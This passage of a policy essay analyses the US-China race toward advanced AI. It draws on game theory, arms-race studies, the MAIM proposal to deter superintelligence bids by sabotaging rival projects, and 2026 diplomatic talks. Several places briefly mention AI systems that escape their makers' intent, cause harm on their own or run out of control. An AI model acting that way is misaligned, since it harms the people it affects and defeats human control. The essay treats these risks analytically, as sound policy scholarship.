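If there are several races, a country can be behind in one and ahead in another, so it has less reason to gamble everything on a last chance. The early Cold War supports this view, because being first to build the atomic bomb did not let the United States dictate terms. It was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during those years. A much more powerful technology might let the first country to build it dictate terms, however, and leaders who believe it will may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

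An AI race also involves more decision-makers than an acute crisis. A government that wants to slow down has to restrain companies that are competing with each other and with foreign rivals. These companies are in a similar position to the divided teams in Bornstein's experiment, which cooperated less than individuals did, though a government can regulate its companies.

### What swerving would mean

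A driver's swerve is obvious, but a country in an AI race can yield partially, whether by slowing down, sharing something valuable or accepting limits. A company might delay a product while continuing to train its successor. It might share its methods for testing models but not the models themselves. A government might accept limits on military AI while its companies develop the same abilities for civilian customers.

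A rival would find it hard to check any of this. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say in the RAND and Perry World House collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

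Vaynman and Volpe's argument fits the 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests because the signatories could detect other tests from a distance but could not agree on inspections. They propose making military AI easier to recognize, for instance with distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the standards, and companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. But a state that wanted to hide a military system would have an obvious reason to leave off the watermark, so the cartel would still need a way to detect cheating.

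Partial and hidden concessions are less humiliating. A government could slow a dangerous project quietly and never admit to yielding. But its rival may not notice, and so may not slow down in return. At Checkpoint Charlie, by contrast, each side could see the other's tanks back up before moving its own.

### When a race is a game of chicken

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the race in stages, starting with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation by both would produce the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds destabilizing "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that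 build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that don't do what their makers intend.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why shared danger matters so much. Suppose first that there is no danger, and that racing alone is worth 5, holding back together 3, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. Now suppose each side that races adds to the risk of a disaster that would lower each side's payoff by 100.

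| Risk added by each side that races | Race alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5% | 3.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −2 | Chicken |
| 3% | 2 | 3 | −3 | −5 | Holding back is always better |

The race is a game of chicken only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is small, each side does better to race whatever the other does, and if it is large, each does better to hold back even if the other races.

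The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If A believes the added risk is 0.5% and B believes it is 1.5%, A will race whatever B does, and B should hold back because it would rather lose than add to the danger. Snyder and Diesing named this combination of preferences "called bluff". The less worried side wins, even if it is wrong about the risk. B would benefit from convincing A that the danger is real, but A may suspect that B's warnings are a trick to slow it down. In Berlin and Cuba, by contrast, neither leader needed persuading that a nuclear war would be a disaster.

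Root's approach draws on the game theory that strategists developed for nuclear weapons, and it has the same weakness, because its results depend on payoffs that the modeller has to choose. American restrictions on chip exports are an open attempt to slow China down, which fits his competitive equilibrium, but they are far milder than sabotage. The two countries have also kept talking about shared risks, so the record to date fits neither pure competition nor full cooperation.

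### Do arms races lead to war?

Studies of arms races offer the closest statistical evidence on long competitions. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He counted a dispute as preceded by an arms race if both sides' military spending had been growing unusually fast. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race (82%), but only 3 of the other 71 (4%).

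Critics objected that Wallace divided large wars into pairs of opponents, so a war between three countries on one side and two on the other could add six cases to his count. Erich Weede pointed out that many of the arms-race cases came from the two world wars. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined related pairs and changed the test for a mutual build-up, requiring both states to have raised military spending by at least 8% a year over the previous three years. By his count, war followed 3 of the 12 disputes with a mutual build-up (25%) and 10 of the 74 without one (14%). With only 12 disputes in the first group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

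Susan Sample later reanalyzed the evidence and found that before the Second World War, military build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to escalate, but after the war they did not. Nuclear weapons are one possible reason for the change.

These studies all begin with disputes, so they can't show whether arms races make disputes more common or deter them. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by starting with pairs of strategic rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. But countries that expect a war have good reason to arm, so a build-up may be a sign of danger rather than its cause.

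These findings apply only loosely to AI, because the researchers all measured military spending or forces, while much of the money in AI is commercial. A country can invest heavily in AI for economic growth, and its rival may not be able to tell that this is the motive. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so Sample's postwar result is more relevant to them than Wallace's 82%. That result is only mildly reassuring, because major powers have fought so few wars since 1945 that even a large effect would be hard to detect.

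### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human abilities across most intellectual work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that if one country were about to build it, its rivals would face a threat to their survival whether that country kept control of the system or lost it. They conclude that the rivals would sabotage the project, either covertly, by interfering with the training of models, or openly, by destroying data centers.

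Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the expectation of sabotage would discourage any country from bidding for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also includes staying competitive and keeping advanced chips away from dangerous groups.

The analogy with mutual assured destruction is weak. In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr points out that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on being able to attack first. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to prevent it.

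American policy towards China's first nuclear weapons is a closer precedent. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States have been more willing to sabotage weaker opponents. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that a nuclear-armed rival might avoid open attacks on AI projects but still attempt covert ones. However, leaders in 1964 may have expected to live with a Chinese bomb, and leaders in an AI race might be less willing to live with a rival's superintelligence.

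MAIM also blurs deterrence and compellence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a threat that stops a country from seeking dominance, but companies are already training more powerful models every year, so obeying the threat would at some point mean halting work under way. Most compellent threats in Sechser's data did not win full compliance. Washington and Beijing, which have never agreed on what the status quo in Taiwan is, would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance.

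A defender of MAIM could fairly reply that sabotage only has to delay a project, not destroy it, and that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. If so, it would be better for governments to discuss the danger in advance than to discover each other's limits in a crisis. But MAIM would then describe a risk more than provide a reliable way to prevent one.

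### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so even a brilliant AI would not give a country an immediate advantage in every field. He thinks this pattern will give leaders little reason to start a preventive war. He is more worried about a series of smaller dangers, such as an AI system causing harm on its own or terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

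His alternative to MAIM has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and show restraint in how they use new abilities.
- The United States would improve its intelligence on AI programmes abroad and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- It would protect its AI infrastructure and prepare society for attacks and accidents.

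Mazarr models his approach on the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War, which made a surprise attack pointless. The comparison fits protected data centers fairly well, since an attacker gains less if the work can continue elsewhere. The survey by Cebul and colleagues also gives some support to the promises, because respondents were less willing to resist China when they read that it had kept an earlier deal. The United States and China would first have to build such a record. The weakest part is continued investment, because each side may see its own investment as self-protection and its rival's as racing.

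Gradual progress reduces the risk of panic, but it may increase the risk of complacency. Jervis argued that people can explain away evidence more easily when it arrives in small pieces, so leaders might not notice a rival's large lead until late. The experiment in Nottingham suggested that people may also get used to a danger that rises in stages.

### Nuclear weapons and the fear of falling behind

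In his paper for RAND and Perry World House, James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, and could never test the whole plan. A threatened country could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find ways to deliver weapons without missiles. Much like Powell, Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk, and a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has only 2% of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

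Fearon's argument fits the record of nuclear crises, in which a larger arsenal has not reliably brought compliance. It also suggests that a country with well-protected nuclear forces could lose the AI race without losing everything. But he accepts that even a small improvement in the chance of a successful first strike could make both sides more afraid during a crisis, and that the countermeasures might bring new dangers.

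Leaders could also believe that a disarming strike is possible when it isn't. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. In the cyber war game by Schneider and colleagues, teams that thought they could disable an opponent's nuclear command system became overconfident. This result is a reason to take Mueller's concern seriously even if Fearon is right about the technology.

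Two other contributors disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies and countries under pressure neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might strike first if it believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

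Kreps's view matches the theory that crises happen when the balance of resolve is unclear. But her remedy needs openness as well as speed, and a close race gives both sides more reason to keep secrets. Speed would also leave less time to correct a mistake, and several of the worst moments in 1962 passed without war partly because someone had time to check. Brundage's concern seems stronger unless the two governments can agree to share more information.

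### How the race could become a crisis

One path would begin with an ultimatum. Suppose American intelligence reported that a Chinese project was months from a decisive advance, and Washington demanded that China stop. The race would then have a deadline and a clear way to yield, but also the usual problems of compellence. Washington would need to specify how far the project had to go back. China would need a way to prove its compliance and some assurance that Washington would not finish its own project during the pause. Quek and Johnston's findings suggest that, if the demand became public, yielding to an American threat would be especially unpopular in China.

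A government might instead keep its work secret and announce a powerful system once it was in use. That would be a fait accompli, like the one Khrushchev attempted in Cuba, and it might come when the rival was least able to reverse it.

Suspected sabotage could be more confusing, because data centers also fail by accident. Suppose sabotage causes 5% of serious failures, and investigators find suspicious code in 80% of sabotage cases and 10% of accidents. Finding such code would raise the chance of sabotage from 5% to only about 30%, but a leader who already expected an attack might treat the code as proof.

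Mueller notes that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening punishment, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Secrecy can also help contain a conflict. Pakistan did not retaliate in 2016 because it denied that India's raids had happened, and a government whose training run had failed could likewise deny an attack and not retaliate. It would be less free to do so if an attack killed people or if the news became public. In the experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, respondents were more willing to use force when an opponent's pressure had led to a death.

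### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The two governments have started building ways to discuss such incidents before one occurs. According to Fudan University, their presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to begin a dialogue on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes American officials as concentrating on national security and managing risk in those talks, while China seemed to value them as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations.

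Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to renew the dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials held a first session that September as part of their regular economic and trade talks, according to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026). After Xi visited Washington the same week, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a continuing AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

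The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963, except that Washington and Moscow set theirs up only after a dangerous crisis. A government could use the channel to explain that a runaway system or a failed test was not an attack, but the other side would still have to believe it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

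Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them may be the most useful part of the dialogue if the two sides disagree about how dangerous the race is, since each could check some of the other's evidence without either having to slow down.

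Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific. It reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention an agreement on military operations. Even if both governments mean the same thing, neither can easily verify the other's compliance, because the same weapon could work with or without a person's approval.

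The competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead. He also said Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could still get because China was developing its own. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

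These are the actions of governments that expect a long competition. They have accepted a few limits that require them to give up little, and neither has publicly demanded that the other stop developing AI. Their nearest fixed deadline concerns trade. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their truce on tariffs and other restrictions runs until 10 January 2027, and that the two leaders expect to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
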